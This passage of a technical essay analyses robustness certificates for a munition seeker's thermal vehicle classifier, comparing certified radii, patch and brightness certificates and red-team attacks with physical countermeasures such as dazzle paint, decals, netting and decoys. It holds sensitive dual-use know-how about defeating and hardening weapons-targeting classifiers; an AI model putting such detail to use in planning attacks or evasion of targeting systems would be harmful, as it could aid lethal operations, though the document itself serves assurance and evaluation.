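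In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, proposes three levels of certification based on risk. Office chatbots would get a 72-hour automated check, while autonomous weapons and targeting systems would need a full assurance case accepted by a joint authority. Courtney would also make adversarial testing a compulsory stage of model testing, whereas the Department of Defense manual leaves it optional. The recommendations do not include certificates or formal verification. But Courtney also complains that each service sets its own standard for what counts as enough evidence, including the sample sizes for robustness demonstrations. This matters for both methods, since the Army and the Navy could give the same certificate quite different weight.

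### The claim for the seeker

Since none of this guidance contains a model claim, a programme would have to write its own. Suppose the contractor delivers the vehicle classifier as a smoothed classifier, and government testers certify it on 1,000 images. A claim that their results could support would read:

> Version 2.1 of the preprocessing software crops each thermal image to 224 by 224 pixels and scales its pixel values to between 0 and 1. Version 4.2 of the seeker classifier then takes a majority vote over copies of the scaled image with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5). On 62 per cent of 1,000 test images, the vote gives the correct class and keeps it under every change to the scaled image with an L2 norm below 1.0. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies and has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. The procedure abstained on 3 per cent of the unaltered images. The images came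 from 1,000 separate approaches flown at two test ranges in May and September, with 250 images of each class, and the contractor never saw them. For new images collected in the same way, the certified share is at least 59 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The 59 per cent figure allows for luck in the choice of test images and for the occasional false certificate. The claim also assumes that the munition runs the same vote in flight, which is a separate question. The claim includes each detail because doubt about any one of them could defeat it.

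| Part of the claim | Doubt | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The contractor retrained the network after the tests | Compare the fielded weights with the certified ones |
| Preprocessing | The software magnifies changes before they reach the classifier | Limit the magnification and restate the radius for the raw image |
| L2 changes below 1.0 | The enemy makes larger changes | Measure real countermeasures through the same camera |
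| 62 per cent certified | Most of the certificates are for one class | Report the share for each class |
| Chance of a false certificate | The certification program has a bug | Recompute with independent software |
| 3 per cent abstention | The enemy causes more abstentions on purpose | Count abstentions under attack |
| Source of the images | The battlefield looks different | Certify images from the expected theatre |

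Preprocessing is easy to overlook. If the software doubles the contrast of a dull scene, a change with an L2 norm of 0.6 in the raw image has a norm of 1.2 when it reaches the classifier, which is outside the certified radius.

A bug in the certification program is a subtler problem, because the software can apply a correct theorem incorrectly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) argues that proofs on paper are not enough for high-assurance uses, and presents a formally verified certification program. The program uses Lipschitz constants and covers dense ReLU networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The smoothed seeker would need a different program, so for now its testers would have to rely on independent recomputation.

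### Where the overclaim fails

The certificates show that no change in a certain set alters the system's answer on certain images. Summarising these results as "the system is robust to adversarial attack" assumes that every attack the enemy can make belongs to that set, and the certificates provide no evidence for this. Raising the certified share from 62 to 100 per cent would not provide that evidence, because the extra certificates would cover the same kind of change.

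The summary also extends the claim from 62 per cent of the images to all of them, and from the classifier to the whole system, which includes a camera, a tracker and a guidance computer. A careful reader would probably notice these changes. The missing premise is easier to overlook because the word "attack" seems to mean the same thing in both sentences.

Writing the premise into the system's scope would do little to solve the problem. Kapusta and colleagues limit their top-level claim to operation within a defined scope, so a contractor might define that scope as engagements in which nobody changes the image by more than 1.0. The claim would then be easy to support but nearly useless, since the enemy has no reason to stay within that limit. Directive 3000.09 also effectively rules this out, because it requires confidence against "realistic and practicable" countermeasures, and what is practicable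 depends on the enemy's equipment.

The argument can be repaired by making the premise a subclaim and gathering evidence for it. Suppose field trials and intelligence show that the enemy's countermeasures change the scaled image by 1.0 or more in at most 10 per cent of engagements. In the worst case, all of these large changes fall on images that the classifier would otherwise have been certain to get right. The classifier would then still be correct in at least 49 per cent of engagements (59 minus 10), provided that the scenes resemble the test images. That figure is less impressive than "robust", but an authority could compare it with a requirement. The authority would also know that the 10 per cent estimate is the weakest part of the argument and the first thing to revisit when the enemy acquires new equipment.

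### Certificates and attacks as bounds

The authority would like to know the classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of images it gets right under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can usually compute this exactly for a large network, but Mangal and colleagues proved that certified accuracy is a lower bound on it. The share of images that the classifier still gets right under a red team's attacks is an upper bound, because a successful attack proves that an image does not count towards robust accuracy.

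Suppose the seeker's classifier gets 840 of the 1,000 test images right without an attack. The red team then attacks the vote with changes of L2 norm below 1.0 and makes it fail on 120 of the 840. Since 620 images have certificates and 720 withstood the attack, robust accuracy on this test set lies between 62 and 72 per cent. The remaining 100 images are unresolved, and each would either fail under a better attack or be certified by a better method.

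From the red team's result alone, the authority would know only that robust accuracy is at most 72 per cent. Suppose a rival contractor offers an ordinary network with no certificates, and it classifies 78 per cent of images correctly under the same red team's attacks. The rival network has the better attack result, but its lower bound is zero, and an enemy who works on a captured munition for a year may find attacks that the red team missed. The rival network could still be more robust, but an authority that chose it would be assuming that its own testers are about as good at finding attacks as the enemy's engineers.

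The gap also shows where further effort would be useful. Allowing for sampling error, the bounds for new images are roughly 59 and 74 per cent. If the programme requires 55 per cent, the classifier passes, and no future attack within the set can change that. If it requires 80 per cent, the classifier fails, and computing tighter certificates would waste money. If it requires 70 per cent, the evidence is inconclusive, and the testers should concentrate on the 100 unresolved images. If it requires 60 per cent, they might only need more test images. If 62 per cent of 5,000 images had certificates, the lower bound would rise to almost 61 per cent.

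Certificates and red-team attacks can also check each other. An attack smaller than 1.0 that succeeds on a certified image contradicts the certificate. At most about one certificate in 1,000 should be false by chance, so several contradictions would point to a bug or to a mismatch between the certified model and the one under attack. Attacks are the only evidence beyond the certified radius. No image can receive a radius above 1.91 with this noise level and number of copies, so the lower bound against changes of size 2 is zero.

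### Objections from both sides

Supporters of formal verification can object that this undervalues a proof. A certificate covers infinitely many changes to an input, yet in an assurance case it is listed beside trial reports and expert opinions. The Department of Defense concedes in its autonomy guidebook that overall confidence in such a case is hard to assess, especially when it rests partly on subjective judgements. A reviewer who is unsure about the overall case might therefore discount the proof too.

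That would be a mistake by the reviewer, and the method doesn't require it. A sound proof settles its own subclaim, so the authority can tell the red team to skip small changes to the 620 certified images, apart from a few checks on the software. Proofs settle more of the whole argument for some systems than for others. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the proved property was close to the requirement, while the seeker's proof covers much less of what the authority needs to know.

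Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that the seeker's claim has so many conditions that it hardly matters. AMLAS supports them by pointing out that a user can learn little about how a network will perform in rain from a proof that it is robust on one image to pixel changes below 0.06. It says such results are meaningful only after someone has translated the threshold into terms that matter in use.

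The rain example is a slightly unfair criticism of certificates, since ordinary sampled tests can deal with rain. But it is reasonable to ask what a certified bound means in physical terms, for attacks as much as for rain. Brightening a block of 10 by 10 pixels by a tenth of the range from black to white is a change with an L2 norm of 1.0. In a thermal image, that might be a panel on the tank's side that is slightly warmer than usual. A heater that turns the same block from black to white makes a change with a norm of 10. A certificate for a norm of 1.0 covers the warm panel but not the heater, and an enemy who can use a heater has little reason to use the panel instead.

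## Do certified sets contain the attacks an enemy would use?

The L2 certificates described so far reach a radius of about 3 at most, and usually 1 or less. An enemy would use paint, netting, heaters and plywood, and most physical changes made with these far exceed that radius when measured in L2 distance.

### Radii in grey levels and pixels

Suppose an enemy alters *k* of the numbers in an image, and the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) is *c*. The squared changes add up to *kc*², so the L2 norm of the whole change is *c*√*k*.

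Nobody would notice if a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels were brightened by one level out of 255, yet the L2 norm of that change is 1.52, three times the radius of 0.5 at which researchers most often report ImageNet results. The image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, and changing each by 1/255 gives a norm of √150,528/255, or about 388/255.

A coloured patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values. If the patch changes them by a root-mean-square of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the L2 norm of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.81 times the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 43 would therefore need noise with a standard deviation about 11 times the range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything through that much noise.

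The same formula converts an L2 radius into an L-infinity one. If no value changes by more than *ε*, and the image has *d* values, then

‖*δ*‖₂ = √(*δ*₁² + … + *δ*_d²) ≤ √(*dε*²) = *ε*√*d*.

A certificate with L2 radius *R* therefore covers every change of L-infinity size below *R*/√*d*. Without further information, no larger L-infinity bound is guaranteed, because changing every value by *ε* gives an L2 norm of *ε*√*d*. For the colour image, a radius of 0.5 gives 0.5/388, about a third of one level. Values in an ordinary image file change in whole levels, so this L-infinity guarantee covers no actual change. The L2 certificate covers slightly more, because it includes one-level changes to up to 16,256 values, about 11 per cent of the total. The seeker's greyscale image has fewer values, and a radius of 1.0 there corresponds to 1.1 levels.

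Movement also produces large norms. Suppose the tank appears as a rectangle 100 pixels high and 0.5 brighter than the ground behind it. If it shifts sideways by one pixel, a column of 100 pixels brightens on one side and another darkens on the other, so the change has a norm of 0.5 × √200, or about 7.1. Cullen and colleagues argue more generally that rotations and shifts are unlikely to fall inside norm-based sets.

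A change outside the certified radius won't necessarily make the network fail, but the certificate doesn't rule it out. Image classifiers usually give the same answer when a vehicle moves by one pixel or the picture gets slightly brighter.

When the munition is twice as far away, the tank covers a quarter as many pixels, so the same paint or heater produces a change with half the norm. At long range, a small certified radius might therefore contain a real countermeasure. But a smaller change can also erase the target. If a tank covers 10 by 10 pixels and is only 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, a change with a norm of 1.0 erases it completely. If the network correctly classifies the pictures with and without the tank, their certified radii can't add up to more than 1.0, because the certified sets would overlap and any image in the overlap would need two different labels. This limit holds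 for every certification method and applies to any camouflage good enough to make a target look like its background.

### Physical attacks on vehicle detectors

Most recent studies of attacks on military or overhead imagery test detectors, which find and label objects in a larger scene, rather than classifiers like the seeker's. These studies usually report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

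The largest effects come from changing the whole vehicle. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to recolour vehicles in photographs. The recolouring was meant to lower a detector's confidence while making the vehicles resemble their surroundings, or something common in the scene such as a field. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work. In the aerial photographs, each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, so an ordinary car fills about 520 pixels. Recolouring that car with a root-mean-square change of 0.2 would produce a perturbation with a norm of about 8.

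| Change to the vehicle | Average precision, Faster R-CNN | Average precision, ViTDet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Small noise, two methods | 83.5 and 98.0 | 82.8 and 97.5 |
| Patch, two methods | 89.2 and 96.5 | 88.6 and 88.7 |
| Recolouring the whole vehicle | 22.9 | 12.4 |

Small noise, the kind of attack that norm-based certificates address most directly, lowered these detectors' scores by at most 15 points, while the recolouring lowered them by at least 75. The recolouring also worked on detectors that the attackers had not used in designing it, reducing their average precision from above 95 to between 19 and 39.

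There are two reasons for caution about this comparison. First, Fang and colleagues observe that small-noise methods work well on classifiers but generally less well on detectors, so noise may be a greater danger to the seeker than the table suggests. Second, the generator made a new colour scheme for each photograph, which an enemy painting a real vehicle can't do. In the physical test, a projector cast the schemes onto small 3D-printed models. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, but this is weak evidence about a painted truck in a field.

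An enemy who prints a decal before the battle can't fit it to each image, so results from attacks fitted to each image probably overstate the threat. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tests decals on vehicle roofs, viewed from above in simulated scenes. One target was a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image. A decal designed for a single picture, with no limit on its colours, made the model miss 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal itself. When one decal had to work on every vehicle and at every height, still with no limit on its colours, the figure was 6.5 per cent. Restricting that decal to printable colours reduced the figure to 3.0 per cent.

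No optimised decal succeeded against detectors more than 2.6 percentage points more often than an unoptimised decal of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues argue that many published success rates come largely from putting any object on the vehicle, and that a study without a plain decal for comparison is hard to interpret.

Each decal was 2 metres across and each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a decal filled about 1,280 pixels. To stay inside an L2 radius of 1.0, it could differ from the paint underneath by at most about four grey levels. The decals were therefore far outside any radius that smoothing can certify, but they had little effect on the detectors.

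Shrestha and colleagues also photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without a printed decal. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded, so they calculate with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below 13.3 per cent, which doesn't rule out the 12.1 per cent they found in simulation. The calculation assumes the 21 pairs are independent, although they came from only seven poses. If each pose counts as one trial, zero successes in seven puts the limit at about 35 per cent.

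*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports much stronger attacks on an older detector, YOLOv3. An adversarial patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, covering a substantial part of a car's roof, cut average precision from 56.2 to 6.0 when pasted digitally into images. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20.0, so again most of the loss did not depend on a carefully designed pattern. Strips laid on the ground around the car, also tested digitally, cut average precision to 7.5.

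In field tests, roof sheets reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level, and strips on the ground reduced it to between 43 and 75 per cent in one of the two locations. These measurements may not be new, since their table cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. The table also has no result for a random sheet, and a fall in confidence doesn't always mean a missed vehicle. Still, the footage shows real cars from 40 and 60 metres up, in sun and shade, so it is better physical evidence than photographs of die-cast models.

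Ordinary camouflage, though not designed to fool a neural network, may matter more than any of these patterns. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence arm, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its average precision was 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The score was 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage, which was tested on fewer vehicle types.

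Most of the vehicles in these pictures were still clearly visible at close range. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart, such as one tank from another. A seeker that only has to distinguish tanks from trucks, buses and empty ground might lose less performance. The camouflaged and uncamouflaged pictures also show different scenes, so some of the loss may have causes other than camouflage, and nobody can use the pictures to calculate the norm of the change camouflage makes.

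A thermal camera responds to heat, so most of this evidence applies to the seeker only indirectly. *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) is a closer comparison, although its targets were people. When someone carried a board with a designed pattern of heat sources, the detector's average precision fell by about 34 per cent in recorded video. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 15 per cent.

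These studies show what physical changes can do to ordinary networks, and none of them attacked a certified model. The changes were too large for L2 certificates to have covered them.

### Dazzle paint, tyres and decoys

Armies are already painting vehicles to try to confuse AI-enabled drones. In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over most of their outer surfaces, including the wheels. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares the patterns to the dazzle paint on British warships in the First World War and says their effectiveness is not yet known. The paint makes the trucks more conspicuous to people, which is a disadvantage only where someone is watching. Newdick adds that it may not work against infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why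 Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thinks the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because the drone's developers can retrain the network on pictures of painted vehicles. The experts Chapple consulted in *Zebra Trucks* agreed. Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

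In tests at TNO, retraining recovered 44 per cent of the average precision lost to camouflage. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add camouflage to their training pictures, and average precision on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9. But the enemy can repaint a truck in an afternoon, and each retrained network would need new certificates.

Russia has also laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. The tyres cover only part of the aircraft, so a patch certificate could in principle address them, although the many tyres cover a lot of the wing.

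Decoys are harder to fit into any certificate. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), Russian forces have painted outlines of aircraft at military sites to misdirect incoming strikes. A plywood tank isn't an altered picture of a real tank, so there may be no original image from which to measure the change. If a classifier labels the decoy "tank", that label can still have a large and valid certified radius, as any wrong label can.

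### Certificates for patches

Researchers can replace the L2 ball with a set that fits a physical attack better. The most developed case is patches, where the attacker chooses one region of limited size, anywhere in the image, and may put anything there.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, kept the vote but removed the noise. Their network classifies one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and each classification counts as one vote. The seeker's greyscale images have 224 columns, so there are 224 bands, one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. If each band is 20 pixels wide and the patch is 32, the patch can touch at most 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 bands.

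Each affected band can move one vote from "tank" to "truck", so the patch can reduce the lead by at most 102. If "tank" wins by 170 votes to 40, its lead of 130 is safe whatever the patch contains. A win by 150 to 60 gets no certificate, because the lead is only 90. The method uses no random sampling, so an unlucky draw cannot produce a false certificate. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified about 57.6 per cent of images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, which cover 2.4 per cent of each thumbnail image. The same classifier was right on about 83.8 per cent of unattacked images.

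A classifier that uses only a thin band of an image loses much of the information in it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) instead gives an ordinary network nearly the whole image, masking small areas in turn. It chooses the masks so that at least one completely covers any patch of the stated size, wherever the patch is.

In the first round, the network classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, the program returns that answer. If they disagree, a mask that gave a minority answer may be covering the patch and revealing the true class. In the second round, the program takes each of these minority masks and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the answer stays the same throughout, the program returns it. If no minority mask passes this test, the program returns the majority answer from the first round.

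Testers can certify a labelled, unattacked image by checking that the network gives the correct class under every possible pair of masks. If an enemy then adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely. With that mask applied, the network receives the same input as it would without the attack, so it gives the correct class, and it still does when any second mask is added. If the first round is unanimous, the answer is therefore correct. If the first round is split, any minority mask with a wrong answer fails the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct class. The program therefore returns the correct class whether it started in the minority or the majority.

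On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1 per cent of images against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the image, with 83.9 per cent accuracy on unattacked images. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, such a patch is about 32 by 32 pixels, and changing it from black to white produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 55. The smoothed classifiers of Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3 per cent of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 1.0, which is far too small to cover that change. The patch certificate is therefore better evidence of robustness to a physical attack on part of a target.

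The patch certificate doesn't replace the L2 certificate, since neither certified set contains the other. For example, brightening every pixel by half a level has an L2 norm of only 0.76 but falls outside the patch set because the change isn't confined to a patch.

The size of the target also limits patch certificates. An ImageNet photograph usually shows its subject large and near the centre, where a patch covering 2 per cent of the image hides only a small part of it. In the aerial photographs that Fang and colleagues used, a whole car takes up about 4 per cent of the image, so the same patch would hide half the car. A pair of masks, each at least as large as the patch, could hide all of it, leaving the network nothing of the car to recognise. Camouflage netting and dazzle paint cover nearly the whole vehicle and would defeat the masks in the same way at any distance. A programme might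 reasonably claim patch protection for the last seconds of flight, when the target fills much of the frame but the munition has less time to change course.

### Certificates for lighting and movement

When a change to the whole image follows a simple formula, the evaluator can add random noise to the number that controls the change instead of to the pixels. A brightness shift, for example, adds the same amount *b* to every pixel. Adding a fixed shift to a random one only moves the centre of the random shift, so the proof of the smoothing theorem applies in one dimension, with |*b*| in place of the L2 norm. If the network classifies the image as "tank" for 99 per cent of random brightness shifts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the vote stays the same for every fixed shift up to 0.2 × 2.33, or about 0.47, ignoring sampling error and the cut-off at black and white.

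That explains how Li could certify 70.0 per cent of ImageNet images against brightness changes within 40 per cent. If the 40 per cent is a share of the full pixel range, the largest change covered has an L2 norm of about 155. No L2 certificate has a radius near that size, because an L2 certificate must cover changes in every direction, while the brightness certificate covers only one.

Rotation is harder to certify because software that rotates an image must estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones, so two successive rotations don't give quite the same picture as a single larger one. Li's method has to bound this error across all the angles between those it samples, and its results are weaker. It certified 30.4 per cent of ImageNet images against any rotation up to 30 degrees either way, and 26.4 per cent against enlarging or shrinking by up to 30 per cent.

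When a camera moves, the change in its image depends on the distance to everything in view. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the camera's position and used a detailed three-dimensional map of a room to compute the resulting images. They certified 81.7 per cent of images against movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the scene. A munition travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about a third of a millisecond, and nobody will have a detailed map of the target's surroundings that includes the target, so for now the result is more useful for indoor robots.

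Sampled tests can often cover changes in lighting, rotation and camera movement. Certificates for these changes matter when an enemy can choose the worst case, for example by parking a tank at the one angle where the network fails.

Separate certificates for two kinds of change also don't cover both changes at once. Suppose a programme has one certificate for patches and another for brightness. A tank with a patch on its side, seen at dusk, lies outside both certified sets, because each set allows only one of the two changes. The programme would need a certificate for the combination, and the certified accuracy for that would be no higher than the lower of the two separate figures, and probably less.

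### Image size and L-infinity radii

Because the L2 radius is divided by √*d*, a smoothing certificate with a fixed L2 radius gives a weaker L-infinity guarantee on larger images. A CIFAR-10 thumbnail has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 1.0 guarantees 4.6 levels in L-infinity. The same radius on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels guarantees 0.66 of a level. A survey, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), describes this shrinkage as one of the method's main challenges.

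One might hope that another kind of noise would do better than the bell curve. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that this largely fails. They considered Lp norms, which raise each change to the power *p*, add the results and take the *p*th root. The L2 norm is the case *p* = 2, and as *p* grows the norm approaches L-infinity. For a broad class of noise in which every pixel gets an independent draw from the same distribution, the largest radius that smoothing can certify for *p* above 2 falls at least as fast as

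1/*d*^(1/2 − 1/*p*).

For L-infinity, 1/*p* is zero and the rate is 1/√*d*, the same as the conversion from Gaussian noise already gives. Some alternatives are worse. For example, with noise drawn evenly from a cube around the image, the L-infinity bound falls as 1/*d*.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) reached a similar limit with a different mathematical argument in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They concluded that, for large images, a method using only the vote shares under random noise can't achieve useful certified accuracy against L-infinity changes much larger than 1/√*d*.

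For Gaussian smoothing, the shrinkage assumes that the noise level stays the same as images grow, but the noise level may be able to increase. Suppose an engineer replaces the seeker's camera with one that has twice as many pixels in each direction. Four pixels now cover the area that one covered before, and averaging four noisy values halves the noise. A network that learned to do this could tolerate twice the noise level, which would double its L2 radius. Since √*d* also doubles, the L-infinity radius would stay the same. Cohen and colleagues made a similar argument for large images, as the survey notes. The argument works less well if the network needs fine detail from the extra pixels, since heavy noise destroys that detail first.

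Later work has also tried to raise the limit for the L2 norm. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from an upper bound on the L2 radius by Wu and colleagues that contains the factor 5/√*d*. This factor multiplies the typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise is about *σ*√*d*, so the square roots cancel and the bound is roughly 5*σ* at any image size. The practical difficulty is still how much noise the network can tolerate. The paper proposes splitting each image into two smaller ones, smoothing them separately and combining the results. This raises the theoretical limit by a factor of up to 2.8, but doesn't by itself give any image a larger certificate.

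Another remedy in the survey, double sampling, collects votes under a second kind of noise. The proof then only has to cover networks that match both sets of votes, which excludes some of the worst cases. Deterministic methods avoid the limit altogether because they use the network's weights and can bound an L-infinity change directly. The interval bounds that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked did this for thumbnails.

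An authority accrediting a weapon should probably worry less about this barrier than researchers do. To use an L-infinity attack, the enemy has to make a small, precise change to every pixel. They could do that if they had broken into the link between the camera and the network, but not by painting objects the camera sees.

### What the enemy can do without a formula

A fair argument for small certified sets is that they contain the changes nobody would spot. If the enemy paints stripes on a truck, reconnaissance will photograph them within days and engineers can retrain the network. An invisible change to the image data leaves no such evidence, so it could keep working for years. A certificate rules that out for the images it covers. Where the L2 ball is the wrong set, an evaluator can choose another, such as those used for patch and brightness certificates.

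Critics answer that no formula can define the enemy's options the way one defines each of these sets. A patch size, a brightness shift or an angle can't describe branches tied to a turret. The set could instead be defined as every picture that an image generator can produce when asked to add camouflage, but the TNO results suggest how that might go wrong. The generator produced believable foliage and netting, but its multi-spectral camouflage looked little like the real thing, so a certificate over those pictures would have covered the wrong camouflage. Training on them lowered average precision on real multi-spectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9.

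Present evidence favors the critics of L2 certificates for weapons that rely on their own cameras. A typical physical countermeasure is several times to several tens of times larger than the available certified radii, and an enemy doesn't need to make it inconspicuous if nobody is monitoring the munition. The critics' case is weaker against patch certificates at close range, where the certified changes resemble something an enemy might stick on a vehicle.

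A field trial could settle the factual part of the disagreement. Testers would record a vehicle through the seeker's own camera, apply a countermeasure, and record it again from the same position. They would then measure the change in the image as it enters the network, and check whether that change lies inside the certified set and whether the network's output changed. The testers should fix the certified set before the trial starts, and the red team should choose the countermeasures, including ones it devises after seeing which earlier attempts failed. Testers should also repeat the procedure with a plain panel or a patch of ordinary paint of the same size, for the reason Shrestha and colleagues give.

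Closely matched pairs of pictures are hard to get. Woo and Lee avoided comparing individual pictures because the viewpoint, light and camera movement always differ a little between flights. Even with a fixed camera, random sensor noise averaging one grey level per pixel would make two pictures of an untouched tank differ by about 1.2 in L2 norm, which is more than a radius of 1.0. Testers could reduce this difference to about 0.25 by averaging 25 frames of each scene. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that testers would need around 100 pairs from a fixed viewpoint to distinguish a 12 per cent success rate from zero.

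Such a trial would estimate how often real countermeasures exceed the certified size, a figure missing from the authority's assurance argument. It would also show the most that certification could achieve. Suppose the testers record 200 pairs and the network fails on 40 of them. If 36 of those failures involve changes outside the certified set, even a network with a certificate for every image could have prevented only the other four.

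## Do sampling and rounding undo the worst-case claim?

A certificate can fail even when the enemy's change lies inside the certified set. Smoothing estimates vote shares from random noise, test teams measure certified accuracy on a sample of scenes, and computers round numbers that the proofs treat as exact. Readers can miss these approximations when they see the word "certified". For an accreditation authority, the choice of scenes matters much more than the noise, which probably matters least even though critics of smoothing concentrate on it. Rounding matters mainly when someone has a reason to cheat.

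### False certificates from noise sampling

With *α* at its usual 0.001, a team that certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates. *LipNeXt* demands absolute guarantees in security-critical uses, which would rule out smoothing at any error rate.

The team can reduce this error across all 10,000 certificates with only a small reduction in the largest radius it can certify. If it divides *α* by 10,000, the chance that any of them is false is at most one in a thousand, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the largest possible radius falls from about 3.81*σ* to 3.60*σ*, or from 1.91 to 1.80 for the seeker, where *σ* = 0.5.

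Most false certificates also overstate the radius only slightly. The failure probability covers any overestimate of the vote share, however small. Suppose the true share for "tank" is 99 per cent, which justifies a radius of 1.163. In the one case in a thousand where the estimate is too high, it typically overstates the radius by about 0.002. The chance of overstating it by 0.1 is below 1 in 10^60. Even when the radius is overstated, the class might not change within it, because the theorem assumes the worst network consistent with the votes.

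An enemy who can make many attempts gains little if they cannot predict the noise. They might run a captured munition a million times and find an altered image that receives a false certificate, but the next munition will draw different noise and probably not repeat the mistake. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* states the necessary condition that the system draws fresh noise for every query and the attacker chooses the change without knowing that noise. If every munition carried the same stored noise, the enemy could search for images on which it gives a false certificate. The bound of one in a thousand would then no longer apply, because it holds only for images chosen independently of the noise.

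Voráček and Hein (2023) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that certificates remain valid when noise is reused in the laboratory, where the test images are fixed in advance, although failures on different images are no longer independent. The expected number of false certificates among 10,000 is still at most ten, but one unlucky set of noise may produce many while most sets produce none.

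### The enemy chooses the scene

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of 500 ImageNet images at radius 0.5. That figure has a sampling error of about 4.4 percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence. False certificates should account for no more than about 0.1 of a point. Reducing the sampling error to one point would take about 9,600 images.

The calculation assumes that each image is an independent draw. If a programme took 500 frames from 25 flights, and the frames within each flight were nearly identical, it would have the equivalent of about 25 images and a sampling error of roughly 20 points. Test reports should therefore give the number of separate flights as well as the number of images.

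A larger sample does not solve the main problem, because certified accuracy combines a worst case with an average. It is a lower bound on

average over scenes *x* of [worst case over ‖*δ*‖ < *r* of whether the classifier is right on *x* + *δ*].

The formula allows for the enemy choosing *δ*, but the enemy also has a good deal of control over *x*. They decide where to park a tank, which way it faces and what stands behind it, and their air defences may determine the range at which the munition first detects it.

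Suppose the seeker's test set contains 250 images of tanks, of which 155, or 62 per cent, are classified correctly and certified at radius 1.0. In 200 of the images the tank stands side-on in open ground, and 150 of those are certified. In the other 50 it faces the camera from among trees, and only 5 are certified. If the enemy parks every tank among trees, facing the likely direction of attack, the relevant figure is 10 per cent, and an adversarial attack well within radius 1.0 has a good chance of success. The 62 per cent is correct for the test set's mix of scenes, but the enemy has no reason to reproduce that mix.

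Testers can report certified accuracy separately for each situation, but they will need many more images. Dividing the 250 tank images among twelve combinations of range, angle and background leaves about 21 images per combination, each with a sampling error of about 21 points. Even if the true figure were 62 per cent everywhere, the lowest of the twelve results would typically be about 45 per cent by chance alone. Reducing the error to five points in each combination would take about 360 images per combination, or more than 4,300 in total, and the enemy may still find a situation that is not among the twelve.

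Deterministic certificates have the same limitation. A Lipschitz network provides a proof for each test image with no noise and no *α*, but the proofs still depend on which images someone chose to test. The ACAS Xu proofs avoided this by covering whole regions of possible encounters, which nobody can do for images of tanks. An authority worried about unfamiliar scenes therefore gains nothing by choosing deterministic verification over smoothing.

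A certificate computed in flight partly avoids the problem because it applies to the image the seeker has received, however unusual the scene. But the authority's evidence that the predicted class is correct still comes from a sample of scenes.

### What rounding does to smoothing

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. The common single-precision format keeps about seven decimal digits. Voráček and Hein showed that even an error in the seventh digit can invalidate a certificate.

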